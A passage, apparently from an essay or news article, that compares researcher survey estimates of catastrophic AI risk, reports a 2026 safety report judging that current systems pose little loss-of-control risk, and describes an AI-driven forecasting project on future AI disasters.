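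Surveys of researchers can help show whether lab staff are unusually frightened. The median estimate of the risk in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 was 10%, but according to Hanania, a quarter of respondents put it at 1% or less and a quarter at 25% or more. Irving's 50% is well into the top quarter. Hanania takes the survey as a sign that the field cannot agree on anything, which is fair about the size of the risk. But three-quarters of respondents put it at 1% or more, so most of them did not dismiss the danger.

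There is more agreement about present systems. Axios notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded they could not make humanity lose control, and Hubinger also called the risk from current models low. Outsiders can watch whether that changes, which is the idea behind the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a new project that Tetlock has joined. The project uses AI systems to forecast disasters caused by AI, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of the world's population. Harford reports that these forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Nobody will be able to score the forecasts of the largest disasters in time, but those of smaller ones can be checked, and the results may show whether the forecasters underestimate the risk.
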